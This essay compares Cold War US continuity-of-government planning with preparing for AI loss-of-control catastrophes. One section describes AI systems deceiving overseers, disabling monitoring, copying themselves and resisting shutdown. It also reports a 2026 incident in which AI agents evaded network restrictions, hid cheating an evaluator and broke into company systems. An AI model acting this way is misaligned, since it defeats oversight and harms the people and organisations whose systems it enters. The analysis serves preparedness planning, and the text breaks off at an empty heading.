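# Cold War continuity-of-government planning as a precedent for surviving AI catastrophe

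## What continuity planning protects, and what an AI catastrophe could threaten

Continuity of government means the arrangements that preserve lawful government authority through a catastrophe. The United States built an elaborate set of them during the Cold War, when a Soviet nuclear attack could have destroyed Washington within an hour. They included protected places from which officials could govern, rules on who would succeed a dead president, and emergency provisions in state law. Federal agencies still write continuity plans. More recently, researchers have begun to ask what would happen if a cyberattack or AI systems that nobody could stop caused the breakdown. The Cold War arrangements are an obvious precedent, but it is less clear how much of them carries over, because planners designed them around one kind of disaster.

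Planners distinguish continuity of government from continuity of operations. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), its rulebook for the executive branch, defines both. Continuity of operations means that a single agency keeps doing its essential work through a disruption, such as a fire at its headquarters. Continuity of government is a coordinated effort within the branches of government to maintain the functions that lead and sustain the country in a catastrophic emergency. A third official term, "enduring constitutional government," covers the survival of the constitutional framework itself, though in ordinary usage "continuity of government" includes that too.

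Government operations and lawful government can each survive without the other. Pensions might still arrive on time under rulers whom nobody had elected or lawfully appointed. A lawful president could also be sitting in a shelter with no one outside to carry out an order.

### What a government has to keep

FEMA tells agencies to plan around four factors: staff and organization, equipment and systems, information and data, and sites. Five factors work better for comparing catastrophes, because they separate the people authorized to give orders from the people who carry them out.

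To begin with, a government needs people with lawful authority. An experienced clerk may know what the treasury should do next but have no power to order it. The person with that power must be alive and able to act, and others must be able to tell who that person is.

Those people need a place to work. FEMA grades alternate sites by how soon they can take over. A "hot" site runs around the clock and can take over immediately. A "warm" site must be working within twelve hours of activation. A "cold" site has basic equipment but no daily staff, so people have to travel there to start it up.

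They also need records, and communications to receive information and advice and to send orders. FEMA treats two kinds of records as essential: those an agency needs to function in the emergency, and those that protect the legal and financial rights of the government and the people it deals with. Losing the second kind may do little harm on the first day, but some weeks later, officials who cannot establish who owns a house or who has paid a tax cannot do much of the work of governing.

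Finally, continuity planning protects the staff and services needed to carry out orders. Many of these are outside government. FEMA uses the term "external dependencies" for vital services from partners over whom an agency has no legal authority. A power company or a commercial data center would be a typical example.

The five depend on one another. For example, a successor may be unable to prove the appointment without records and cannot announce it without communications.

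### Succession, devolution and reconstitution

Suppose the head of a pension agency dies. The deputy takes over the post and its powers, or, if the deputy is also dead, the next official on a list does. This is called succession, and the list is the line of succession. FEMA uses the term "out of area successor" for someone on the list who works far from headquarters and from the other successors. Including such a person keeps a single event from eliminating everyone on the list.

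If an attack leaves nobody at the agency's headquarters able to work, staff at a distant regional office, whom the agency chose in advance, take over the headquarters' authority and approve the month's payments. This is called devolution. It differs from relocation, in which the usual staff continue their work at another site, and is meant for cases in which those staff are dead, cut off or out of time.

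Reconstitution is the return to normal government. Headquarters reopens with surviving and replacement staff, the regional office gives back the powers it took on, and staff record in the main database all the payments that office approved on paper. If the regional office kept those powers, the emergency would have permanently changed the government.

The official wording may be changing. FEMA's definitions rest on a 2016 presidential policy, and a newer National Continuity Policy memorandum dates from January 2025. Two months after that memorandum, President Trump ordered a review of every national continuity policy in *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025). The concepts are much older than these documents and do not depend on them.

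### The nuclear problem

The White House, the Capitol and the Supreme Court stand within about three kilometers of one another. On a working day in the 1950s, one large weapon could have killed the president, the vice president, Congress, the justices and most of the cabinet. A line of succession works well when one person dies, but poorly when a single attack can kill everyone near the top of it.

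A bomber flying at 800 kilometers an hour would take nearly ten hours to cover the roughly 7,800 kilometers from Moscow to Washington. Even if radar detected it only partway, officials could at least expect to have hours of warning, enough to drive people out of the city.

Missiles took that time away. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of American radars that entered service in the early 1960s, gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A missile launched from Russia arrives in thirty minutes or less. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and disarmament specialist, told The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have at most ten of those minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles in reply. Submarines could fire from closer range, and documents collected by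 the National Security Archive (2019) show that American planners worried about such a strike on their missile fields. According to a critique from inside the Carter administration, a president could decide on retaliation within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do ..."

Most of these figures come from the debate over when to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders in both countries feared that a first strike could disable their command and control, so they kept some weapons ready to fire within minutes (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). Continuity planners had, if anything, a harder problem, because moving a government takes vehicles, roads and many people who may be asleep or in meetings, while a launch order takes only a president and a working line to the forces. Fifteen minutes might be enough to get a president to a helicopter, but not to gather a cabinet.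 Anything meant to survive therefore had to be somewhere else before the warning came, which is why planners turned to staffed bunkers, distant successors and devolution.

Current federal policy extends this reasoning. The 2020 strategy that FEMA quotes calls on agencies to perform essential functions without delay and to assume that "adequate warning of a threat may not be available." The Department of Defense likewise treats distributed operations, in which work already runs from several places at once, as a primary element of its continuity planning.

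Warnings of an attack were unreliable as well as short. On November 9, 1979, the military command that watches for missiles reported a Soviet attack, and an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. He was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The apparent cause, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, was a routine test of an overworked computer system. A continuity plan that has to start within minutes must rely on warnings as unreliable as this one.

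### Three breakdowns to set beside it

A cyberattack on government systems can knock out communications, records and the services that run on them without hurting anyone, damaging buildings or putting officials' authority in doubt. FEMA borrows the term "high value asset" for information or a system so critical that an agency could not properly do its work if it were lost, corrupted or inaccessible to staff. Corruption is the least like bomb damage because officials may use a falsified register for months without noticing, whereas a burned archive is plainly gone. Distance also offers less protection, since an attack can reach a backup office two hundred miles away if it shares a network with headquarters.

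The federal government takes this threat seriously. The March 2025 order lists cyberattacks alongside wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as risks to prepare for, though it does not mention AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes agency heads accountable for defending national security systems. That memorandum is about keeping attackers out, which is a separate problem from governing after they have got in.

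The other two breakdowns are forms of loss of control, a phrase that different authors use differently. The definition with the broadest backing comes from a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the survey, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible." Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the systems must be capable enough to undermine control, be inclined to use their capabilities that way, and operate in a setting that gives them the access and opportunity. They set aside what they call passive loss of control, where people come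 to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

An AI catastrophe could be accidental, with no AI system working against anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes groups of AI systems that interact faster than people can oversee them. In a "cascade event," a feedback loop spreads through loosely connected systems, much as automated trading can make a stock market plunge within minutes. In another scenario, AI systems automatically compete for a resource, such as energy or available cash in the financial system, and exhaust it before anyone can intervene. In either case, officials would keep their legal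 authority and, at first, their offices and telephones. They would be short of time to respond, and later they would also be short of the services that the failing systems had supplied.

Gruetzemacher also counts "slow capture" as accidental. Over years, institutions grow dependent on AI, staff lose the skill to do the work themselves, and oversight decays. Slow capture and the cascade fit only loosely with the definition, whose wording Gruetzemacher adopts from Bengio and colleagues. Slow capture looks much like the passive case that they set aside, and a cascade does not require their second condition, the propensity to undermine control. Other experts do define loss of control this broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it can involve one system or many, and can be accidental or intentional. The cascade is more useful for a comparison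 with nuclear war, because slow capture has no moment at which anyone would activate a plan.

In the adversarial form, an AI system works against human control. It might deceive its overseers, disable monitoring, or copy itself to other machines. Gruetzemacher's examples range from a "nuisance rogue," which resists shutdown but is not hard to contain, to a capable system that is deeply embedded in infrastructure and has prepared for attempts to stop it. In between is a capable system that has just broken free and, for a short period, has no backups and still depends on computers that people can identify. A swarm of weaker agents copying themselves across cloud services and household devices would be hard to stop because there would be no single place to switch them off. A government facing a deceptive system might have no good reason to believe what it hears, even over working telephones.

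Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities this would take. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that it was chiefly a failure of corporate oversight and that the panel neglects ordinary corporate liability. The panel partly agrees. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of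 Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. On the stricter definition, the incident was not a loss of control, because people stopped it. But whoever was to blame, the agents took several of the steps that the adversarial case requires, and they did so outside a laboratory.

### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." The 2026 edition instead distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and Gruetzemacher builds on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly, people can still plan to stop the systems, remove the threat and rebuild. Only work done before control is lost can help when regaining it is impossible, which could mean extinction but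 could also mean that humanity survives indefinitely with no real say in its future. Gruetzemacher argues that some of this earlier work, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate, could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though still costly.

Continuity-of-government planning applies only to catastrophes that leave someone to govern. Even in those cases, AI planners face a problem that nuclear planners did not, which is deciding when an emergency response should begin. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

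Much of the damage could come from the government's own response. In the worst cases, containing an AI system, or stopping it from operating freely, might involve cutting off networks or electric power, which officials depend on as much as the AI system does. Gruetzemacher therefore argues for continuity planning, because leaders who know that their institutions can govern through such a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need to.

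## The federal relocation sites and how they were tested

American officials rehearsed governing from outside Washington on and off from the 1950s to the early 1990s. Those rehearsals and the audits and press reports about them are the most direct evidence on whether a government can leave its capital at short notice and keep governing.

### The sites

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American planners soon stopped assuming that distance would protect the country. *State Constitutions and Legislative Continuity in a 9/11 World* (Daleo 2009) quotes a warning in a 1950 federal civil defense plan that Americans would now have to live with the risk of a "sudden devastating attack" on their own soil. The Library of Congress considered moving the nation's most important documents out of the capital. At the government's request, the telegraph company Western Union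 asked its shareholders to let surviving directors fill their dead colleagues' seats if an atomic attack left the board too small to act.

The Truman and Eisenhower administrations built two large underground installations (Mann, *The Armageddon Plan*, 2004). Mount Weather, in Virginia's Blue Ridge Mountains, was mainly for the civilian agencies, and Raven Rock, near Camp David on the Pennsylvania-Maryland border, was mainly for the military. Either could also serve as the president's wartime command post.

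In January 1955, when the United States was close to war with China, Eisenhower told congressional leaders that someone ought to plan for moving them in an emergency. Five months later they still had nowhere to go, according to *Civil Defense, 1955*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Transportation. The government eventually built Congress a $14 million bunker with 800 beds under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia.

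These bunkers could hold only a small part of the government. For the rest, planners meant to take over universities, public and private buildings, and federal land outside Washington. These sites were away from the city but offered little protection against a bomb that fell nearby.

### Operation Alert, June 1955

The Federal Civil Defense Administration, which was responsible for protecting civilians, ran national drills called Operation Alert. Eisenhower went underground during a drill in 41 cities in June 1954, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Tests Civil Defence In Atomic Attack*. The drill of June 15, 1955 was much more ambitious. A month beforehand, Eisenhower signed the White House's *Memorandum to Federal Agencies Directing Participation in a National Civil Defense Exercise* (1955). In it, he told the heads of all departments and agencies that preparedness could deter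 an attack as well as limit the damage.

*Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), a newspaper report from two days before the drill, describes the plan. Most of Washington's 227,000 federal employees would leave their buildings when the sirens sounded, wait a few minutes and go back to work. Another 15,000 key officials and staff would travel, mostly by car, to relocation sites 30 to 300 miles away. The sites lay in an arc from the southwest of the city to the northwest. Winds there usually blow from the west, so most of the sites would probably have been clear of the fallout from a bomb on Washington. For three days the president, the cabinet and the others at the sites would work on the problems they expected to face in the first month of a nuclear war.

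Fallout was a new concern. In March 1954 the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, spreading radioactive dust over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. The New York Times explained that on land the dust would have killed nearly everyone in the open across an area about the size of New Jersey. The Times, as quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation, called the 1955 drill the first to take account of fallout and the first in which the government actually left the capital.

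The imaginary attack began at 1:22 p.m. in New Bedford, Massachusetts, and reached southern California within four minutes. A bomb equivalent to five million tons of TNT struck New York. The newspaper report lists 49 cities and six places in outlying territories as targets, while the official history gives 55 cities and six such places. That evening the Federal Civil Defense Administration estimated that the attack had killed five million people, injured almost as many and left ten million homeless. Fallout could have paralyzed vital centers for weeks.

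Washington had more than three hours to prepare for the simulated bomb, which was due a little after 3:25. Eisenhower left the White House by car just after noon, and the sirens sounded soon afterwards. Traffic was light, and the car reached 70 miles an hour. The route was secret, but children along it shouted "Hey, Ike" as he passed. During the drive, the president signed a proclamation of a civil defense emergency, and someone in the car radioed the news to the head of the Civil Defense Administration. The secretary of the treasury, who had driven himself, was already at the meeting place when Eisenhower arrived. Daleo, who also draws on the Times, writes that the upper levels of the executive branch dispersed to about thirty hideouts, and that the government had not left the District of Columbia since the War of 1812.

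Eisenhower spoke to the country from the relocation site, which PBS describes as a tent city. He said the exercise was meant to find out whether the government could continue in an emergency with "no interruption in the business that must be carried on." The networks had only an hour's notice. Two television networks, NBC and DuMont, showed the speech live, and the main radio networks also carried it. After a ninety-minute meeting with senior officials, Eisenhower drove on to a second hideout in the mountains.

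The executive branch could therefore get its leaders out of the city in an afternoon, but the conditions were favorable. Everyone had known the date for a month, the roads were clear and the telephones worked. Some officials left before the warning, including the secretary of defense, who joked that he owed his early start to "superior intelligence." The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, stayed at his desk through the simulated explosion and left for New York at four o'clock. Congress carried on as usual in the Capitol.

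Communication with the public went badly, and reporters joked that "everything is simulated but the confusion." The Civil Defense Administration had gathered more than a hundred of them at an emergency press center. One newspaperman had already published its location because he missed the briefing on secrecy, and reporters who arrived the night before could hear the hotel bellboys discussing what was about to happen. During the drill, official announcements came hours after the wire services had reported the same imaginary attacks, and the reporters read about them on a bulletin board.

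Outside Washington, results varied by city. Houston cleared 275 downtown blocks to its officials' satisfaction. In Atlanta, Honolulu and Los Angeles, government workers went to shelters and most other people ignored the sirens. Philadelphia was one of thirteen cities that had no advance notice of being a target, and most of its drivers and pedestrians kept moving. The civil defense director in Peoria, Illinois, refused to take part because he did not want to ask volunteers to give up a day's work to "run around with arm bands on."

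Some of the sharpest criticism came from officials. A deputy director of civil defense for the District of Columbia lost his job for refusing to join the evacuation, which he considered a show and not a drill. New York's governor, Averell Harriman, took shelter as required but complained that the administration had never told him what a governor was supposed to do. New York State had made it a crime to ignore the drill, with penalties of up to $500 and a year in jail. Between 27 and 29 pacifists, including Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, sat in City Hall Park until the police arrested them. Pace University's *anti civil defense drill protests* explains that they considered it futile to take shelter from a nuclear attack. A Times editorial, by contrast, judged the exercise a success because it had shown people how many would die.

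That may be a fair account of what the drill did for the public, but it has little to do with whether officials could govern from thirty scattered sites. Interest in testing that did not last. Meisler's *Charade of Civil Defense* mocks a later Operation Alert in which Congress again ignored the drill, Eisenhower spent the day elsewhere and a single top official went through the motions in Washington.

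### Martial law, first improvised and then drafted

The proclamation that Eisenhower signed in the car was based on the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950. During the exercise he also proclaimed mock martial law, under which military authority would replace ordinary civil government. The martial law proclamation had much less legal preparation behind it.

Some months later, Charles Fairman, a law professor at Harvard, told a congressional subcommittee that the declaration of martial law had been a mistake. The Harvard Crimson's *Fairman Asks for Wartime Law Plan* summarizes his testimony. Fairman believed officials had realized only at the last moment how much control a president would have to take after such destruction. Existing law did not give the president enough power, so the attorney general settled on "limited martial law" as a bridge between the national government and the states.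 Fairman thought the declaration had probably been rushed. He argued that Congress should provide in advance for civil government to continue, and that if military government proved necessary, it should operate under laws Congress had passed.

The administration drew a narrower lesson, that the president needed certain documents prepared before an emergency. The White House's *[Defense] Emergency Action Papers* (1956), a top secret paper for a cabinet meeting that March, cites Operation Alert as proof of this need. It gave agencies guidelines for deciding which actions were of "supreme national importance" and for drafting and distributing the documents to carry them out. Martial law was still part of the planning. In April 1956, according to MuckRock's *The top secret Cold War countermeasure*, officials briefed the departments on Plan C, under which the government would declare martial law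 and immediately detain 12,949 people whom it considered likely threats.

By 1977 the government no longer planned to impose martial law, and civil law would stay in force. The president and vice president each kept a portfolio of twenty draft documents for general nuclear war, known as Presidential Emergency Action Documents and first issued in 1957. One would suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a detention, but only if absolutely necessary. Several were messages to Congress with bills attached.

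This answers part of Fairman's objection. A president with reviewed drafts on hand is less likely to declare martial law in a panic than one whose lawyers are improvising. But Fairman had wanted Congress to settle the rules openly and in peacetime. The drafts remained secret, and Congress would not have seen its own emergency bills until after an attack.

### The auditors' findings

In the 1970s the Federal Preparedness Agency was responsible for keeping all this in working order. It set policy for continuity of government and coordinated the plans of thirty federal agencies. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the results several times in little more than a year.

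GAO first reviewed the civil defense program as a whole. *Civil Preparedness Activities* (1977) found that the program did not give enough thought to how government would continue to operate after an attack. GAO then surveyed the emergency teams that were supposed to run federal operations across the country from six underground Federal Regional Centers. For *Validation of Federal Regional Centers' Emergency Manning* (1977), it sent a questionnaire to a statistical sample of the staff assigned to these teams.

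| What GAO asked about | Share of team members |
|---|---|
| Would be available in an emergency | 72% |
| Had visited their assigned center | 42% |
| Had written instructions for their duties | 41% |
| Had some credential for getting into the center | 37% |
| Had received a briefing in the past 12 months | 29% |
| Had taken part in an exercise at the center in the past 18 months | 21% |

Another 5 percent had never been to their center but knew the way. The first figure is the least reliable because it is a forecast of what people would do in a nuclear crisis. The other figures are worse, and they concern facts that respondents were unlikely to get wrong. Almost two-thirds of the people who were supposed to run the government from these centers had no credentials to show at the entrance. Even so, about four in ten felt at least somewhat prepared, roughly twice as many as had recently practiced.

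The main audit, GAO's *Continuity of the Federal Government in a Critical National Emergency: A Neglected Necessity*, followed in April 1978 and covered the whole system, from top-level guidance to the state of the buildings. GAO found that the Preparedness Agency's planning assumptions were out of date and that the groups meant to coordinate the agencies seldom met. Agencies had not finished assigning people to emergency teams, had often trained them poorly, and had not completed the arrangements for calling them up. Some relocation facilities lacked basic requirements. Participation had also fallen in the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of civilians, largely business executives, who had agreed to take government posts in a war. The Preparedness Agency might also have struggled to work out what an attack had destroyed, because of problems in its data on national resources.

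GAO traced much of this to a lack of authority. The Preparedness Agency could issue guidance but could not enforce it, so each agency planned in its own way. Neither the agencies' reports on their own plans nor the Preparedness Agency's reviews of them revealed the deficiencies.

Other officials largely agreed. In 1977 the Preparedness Agency graded the plans of the departments that mattered most for continuity and concluded that, with a few exceptions, they might falter in a grave crisis. William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, was harsher about the agency. In *A Review of Continuity for Government Programs*, a White House memorandum from late 1978, he wrote that it had deteriorated so far that it no longer had the staff to review its own programs and could not get every agency to review its share of the president's emergency documents. Odom was arguing for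 a new study under White House control, so he had reason to emphasize the agency's failings. But GAO, which had no such stake, had described the same lack of staff and authority about six months earlier.

### The teams of the 1980s

The Reagan administration worried about decapitation, a strike that kills or cuts off a country's civilian leaders. Its war plans called for such a strike on the Soviet Union. Bunkers did not solve the problem, because the president might not reach one in time, and finding the next living person in the line of succession could take too long in a nuclear war.

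Mann, a journalist who reconstructed the program from participants' accounts, reports that three teams would leave Washington for three different places if an attack had begun or seemed imminent. Each team had a cabinet member who was ready to become president, an experienced chief of staff, and officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and various domestic agencies. If the Soviet Union found and destroyed one team, the next would take over. ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) puts each team at about fifty people and reports that key participants discussed the exercises with its journalists, so Mann is not the only source for the story.

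The chiefs of staff were often people who had left the executive branch. Donald Rumsfeld was running a pharmaceutical company and Dick Cheney was a congressman, but both had been chief of staff in Gerald Ford's White House. Any cabinet member who was free could take a turn, and Agriculture Secretary John Block and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige both did. Mann thinks some of these presidents-in-waiting would have been figureheads for a more experienced chief of staff.

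The teams practiced at least once a year. They gathered at Andrews Air Force Base in the middle of the night and flew to a disused military base or an underground bunker, where a convoy of lead-lined trucks brought the communications equipment. They worked in the early hours and ate army rations. An exercise lasted almost two weeks, with each team working three or four days before handing over to the next as though it were about to come under attack. Officials once spent three days in the air in a converted Boeing 747, refueling in flight, to show that a president could govern from it.

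In some circumstances the program would have bypassed the legal rules of succession. The planners considered reassembling Congress after an attack but decided that "it would be easier to operate without them," as one of them told Mann. They thought replacing dead members would take too long, and a new Congress might elect a speaker of the House whose claim to the presidency would look stronger than a secretary of agriculture's. Reagan set up the program by secret executive order, without asking Congress to authorize it by law.

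The program was a far more serious rehearsal than Operation Alert. The same leaders came back year after year, and the planners deliberately made conditions hard and assumed that the enemy would be hunting for the people in charge. The program continued under George H. W. Bush, who had supervised parts of it as vice president. Officials ended it early in the Clinton administration because they decided that no remaining enemy could decapitate the American government. Some of the same people drew on the practice on September 11, 2001.

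### Too little warning

Washington had three hours' warning in 1955, which was realistic for a bomber attack. Once missiles had cut the warning to about fifteen minutes, planners could move people either faster or earlier.

Planners tried to move officials faster. By 1977, if radar detected a launch, the president could order helicopters to collect the officials in the line of succession. Each official had a folder with a photograph and a map of the pickup point. In the Preparedness Agency's first test, in June 1977, a stand-in for the attorney general was in the air eight minutes after leaving the office. The official who reported the result found it encouraging but did not think the helicopter would have survived a nuclear explosion. A real attack would probably have gone worse, because there were too few helicopters and some would have had to wait for several officials and their staffs.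 The planners had also designed the procedure around missiles from Soviet territory, but missiles from submarines would have arrived much sooner.

Moving people earlier was more promising, and officials kept returning to the idea. Plan C, in 1956, was to take effect when war looked imminent. In 1977 the president could have ordered essential staff to leave quietly for their sites during a worsening crisis, while the successors stayed in Washington. The teams of the 1980s were also supposed to leave before the missiles landed.

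To leave early, a president has to decide that war is coming while there may still be a chance to prevent it. A Soviet leader who noticed the American government leaving its capital could easily have read it as preparation for a first strike. False alarms like the one in November 1979 would have made a cautious president slower to give the order. None of the exercises tested that decision, because the participants already knew they were going. The relocation plans were good for a crisis that built up over days, but the planners never had a convincing answer to a surprise attack, except to keep someone with authority outside Washington at all times.

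### Secrecy

A bunker that can withstand a nearby explosion may not withstand a direct hit, so its safety depends partly on the enemy not knowing where it is. The Greenbrier bunker, Congress's only wartime relocation site, relied on this secrecy for some three decades. Its use ended after Ted Gup described it in The Washington Post Magazine on May 31, 1992. Congressional leaders and security officials had asked the Post to drop the story, but its editors accepted the view of Gup's sources that the bunker was a "self-perpetuating anachronism." Within a day of publication, the speaker of the House had written to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney to recommend ending support for it.

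Secrecy also kept the plans for Congress from most of its members. According to Odom, only two knew about them in 1978. The others could not have practiced, and in an emergency they would have had to follow instructions they had never heard of, from people they had no particular reason to trust.

The Reagan planners dealt with the first problem well. Their teams changed locations between exercises, traveled at night to avoid satellites, and sometimes sent decoy convoys. The Soviet Union could not target every disused base in the country, so exposing one location would have done little harm.

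The planners hid the legal arrangements along with the locations, which made the second problem worse. Hardly anyone outside the program knew that a secretary of agriculture might claim the presidency under it. The planners spent time on how such a person could convince the public, allied governments and Moscow that the claim was real. One idea was to have the new president order an American submarine to surface, as proof of control over the armed forces. That might have impressed Soviet commanders, but a governor in Ohio still would not have known who was lawfully president. At one point planners considered including the governors of Virginia and Maryland and the mayor of Washington, but they dropped the idea because none of the three had the right security clearance. Protecting the teams did not require hiding the legal arrangements, since Congress could have passed a public law on who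 takes over and left the locations classified.

### Families

Gup's sources said that members of Congress would have refused to go to the Greenbrier because they would have had to leave their spouses and children behind in the target area. Tip O'Neill, a former speaker of the House, told Gup that the idea had always seemed farfetched.

Exercises cannot show whether officials would leave their families behind in a real attack. An official who drove to Virginia for the June 1955 exercise expected to find the family alive afterward. GAO's survey, in which 72 percent of team members counted as available, has the same limitation. Predictions made decades later about what several hundred legislators would have done are not strong evidence either, and some would surely have gone. But even a few refusals could do damage. A successor who stays behind leaves a gap in the line of succession, and a team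 that loses its communications specialists may not be able to reach anyone.

The planners seem to have had no real answer to the problem of officials' families. The only provision Mann mentions is a Washington telephone number that the wives of Cheney and Rumsfeld, who did not know where their husbands had gone, could call in an emergency. Making room for families would have multiplied the number of beds, vehicles and people who knew the secret, which conflicted with the planners' other aims.

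### Upkeep

The failures that GAO found in 1978 were old. Continuity programs had gone through major reviews in 1962 and 1970, and Odom wrote that nobody had corrected anything after either of them. The 1970 study never reached a meeting of the National Security Council. Odom's explanation was that an attack seemed unlikely while the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, so its leaders could safely neglect their own protection until that lead was gone.

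This is plausible, but GAO's findings also suggest a more ordinary cause. Preparing for nuclear war took up some of each department's money and staff time every year and brought no visible return. The agency that wanted the work done could not compel anyone to do it. In 1977 it asked to restore an earlier arrangement under which it had paid departments for their emergency planning.

Under Reagan, a new National Program Office had its own building, a two-star general in charge and a secret budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. Reagan personally chose the team leaders, and the vice president supervised some of the work. This support kept the exercises going for about a decade. But in 1991 a CNN investigation aired allegations of waste and abuse in the contracts and claims that the communications gear malfunctioned. Because the program was secret, few people outside it could check whether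 the equipment worked. The program also depended on the interest of particular presidents and the threat from a particular enemy, and the government dropped it when both were gone.

### Leaders without an administration

In 1955 the government tried to move 15,000 people, about one in fifteen of its Washington employees. In the 1980s a team of about fifty practiced running the entire federal government. Much of the secret budget went to equipment for talking to military commanders, and the planners mainly wanted someone who could give lawful-looking orders minute by minute in a nuclear war and then negotiate an end to it. Fifty people might have managed that, but they could not have assessed the damage to several dozen cities, rationed fuel or paid anyone's salary.

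A surviving president would still have been valuable. In a passage of its 1978 audit that Daleo quotes, GAO warned that without an effective central authority, a disaster does more harm, recovery takes longer and anarchy becomes more likely. An authority whose orders nobody can carry out would hardly be effective.

In the 1970s, planners ranked the rest of the government into three categories. Departments in Category A had work that could not stop before, during or just after an attack. They split their emergency staff into five teams, three at the federal level and two in the regions, so that one of them might survive. Agencies in Category B were to resume work as soon as conditions allowed, and all others, in Category C, would wait for instructions. This was a sensible way to spread a small surviving staff over a lot of work, and it gave a leader in a bunker staff to contact. But it required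 each agency to know which of its tasks were essential, and in 1978 GAO found that some had not worked this out.

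## Replacing a president or a Congress

The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 and the Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, still determine who takes over when a president dies or cannot act. Under the Act, a secretary of agriculture in a bunker in the 1980s could have lawfully claimed the presidency only if the president, the vice president and seven other people were dead or unable to serve. At most steps these rules identify one person, so they can work within minutes. Congress is much harder to replace, because neither chamber can do business without a majority present and the Constitution requires an election to fill a House seat.

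### Who becomes president

When a president dies, the vice president becomes president and nominates a new vice president, who takes office once majorities of both chambers agree. If both offices are empty, the speaker of the House is next in line under the 1947 act, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator. The cabinet comes next, from the secretaries of state, treasury and defense down to the secretary of homeland security. Anyone on this list must meet the constitutional requirements for a president, such as being a natural-born citizen, and must give up the old post to act as president.

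The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 favors the leaders of Congress over the cabinet. A cabinet member who is acting as president must give up that role if the House later elects a speaker who qualifies and wants the job, which is why the Reagan planners worried about reassembling Congress. Some legal scholars doubt that legislators belong in the line of succession, because the Constitution tells Congress to choose an "officer," which may mean someone in the executive branch.

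If the president is alive but unable to serve, the Twenty-fifth Amendment provides two ways to transfer power to the vice president. In one, a president who is about to have surgery, for example, can hand over power by writing to the leaders of both chambers of Congress, and can take it back the same way. Senators hoped that presidents would step aside more willingly if they were sure of getting the office back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 4*.

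If the president cannot or will not write that letter, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president takes over at once. A president who disputes this gets the powers back unless the same group objects within four days. Congress then has about three weeks to decide, and the vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each chamber agree. If Congress could not meet in that time, the president would get the powers back.

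Both routes need a working vice president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) lists four situations that the amendment does not deal with:

- The president is unable to serve and there is no vice president.
- The president and vice president are both unable to serve.
- The vice president alone is unable to serve.
- Someone lower on the list is acting as president and becomes unable to serve.

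Suppose a bomb leaves the president and the vice president in comas. The president cannot transfer power by letter, and the cabinet needs the vice president's agreement to declare the president unable to serve. If the president then dies, the vice president becomes president while still unconscious. The 1947 act allows the speaker to take over when both leaders are unable to serve, but no law specifies who decides that they are.

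Congress could fix this by ordinary law. One suggestion is to let the next person in line decide together with a majority of the cabinet. Some commentators think the next in line can already decide alone, but that would leave the decision to the person who stands to gain the presidency.

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment's drafters deliberately left "inability" undefined so that later officials could deal with emergencies nobody had foreseen. A president who was healthy but completely cut off might count as unable to serve, but the vice president and most of the cabinet would still have to reach one another to declare it.

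The State of the Union address brings the president, the vice president, the leaders of Congress and nearly all of the cabinet together in the House chamber. One cabinet member eligible for the presidency, the designated survivor, spends the evening under guard elsewhere. The practice dates from the Cold War. It takes little effort and makes sure that someone can act as president after a single attack, but it does nothing to preserve a majority of Congress.

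### Filling empty seats

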